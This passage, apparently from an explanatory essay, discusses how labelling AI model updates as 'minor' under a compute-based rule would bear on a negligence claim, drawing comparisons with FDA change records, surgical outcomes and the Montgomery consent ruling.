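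The objection is much stronger against a rule requiring full evaluation of every update than against the measured-difference rule. An update that makes a model safer should pass the standing tests quickly, and would need a full evaluation only if something else had got worse.

### What a "minor" label can show in a negligence claim

A person harmed by an update might sue the developer for negligence. In general, the claimant would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Any view of how a "minor" label would affect the case is an inference from these general principles, not from decided cases about software updates, and the answer could differ between countries.

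The label would probably be useful evidence of what the developer considered and when. The FDA requires manufacturers to document changes even when they don't apply for a new clearance, and a good record would include the version used for comparison, the risks the staff considered and the test results. If the record shows a sensible comparison and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, the developer has a fair defence, even if the label turned out to be wrong.

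The label "minor" alone would be very weak evidence that a change was safe, because it is the opinion of a company that had an interest in avoiding review. A court would also be unlikely to treat staying below a regulatory threshold as conclusive proof of reasonable care, particularly if the threshold measured something unrelated to the harm, such as computing power. In the example, all seven updates were "minor" under the rule on compute per change.

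A series of such labels might count against the company, because seven records that each compared a version only with the one before would show that nobody had checked the total change. Courts often consider how easily a defendant could have prevented a harm, and this company could have compared the original model with the latest one by asking both a few hundred questions. The bowel surgeon would have a better excuse, since she would have needed about 440 patients in each group to detect the rise in her complications.

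The claimant would still have to prove that a proper review would have made a difference. That could be difficult if the available tests would have missed the problem. For example, a review of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer might have missed the problem before the randomised trial. Classing a change as minor under the hospital's policy also would not settle what a surgeon had to tell the patient under the Montgomery ruling, because a reasonable patient might well care about the change.
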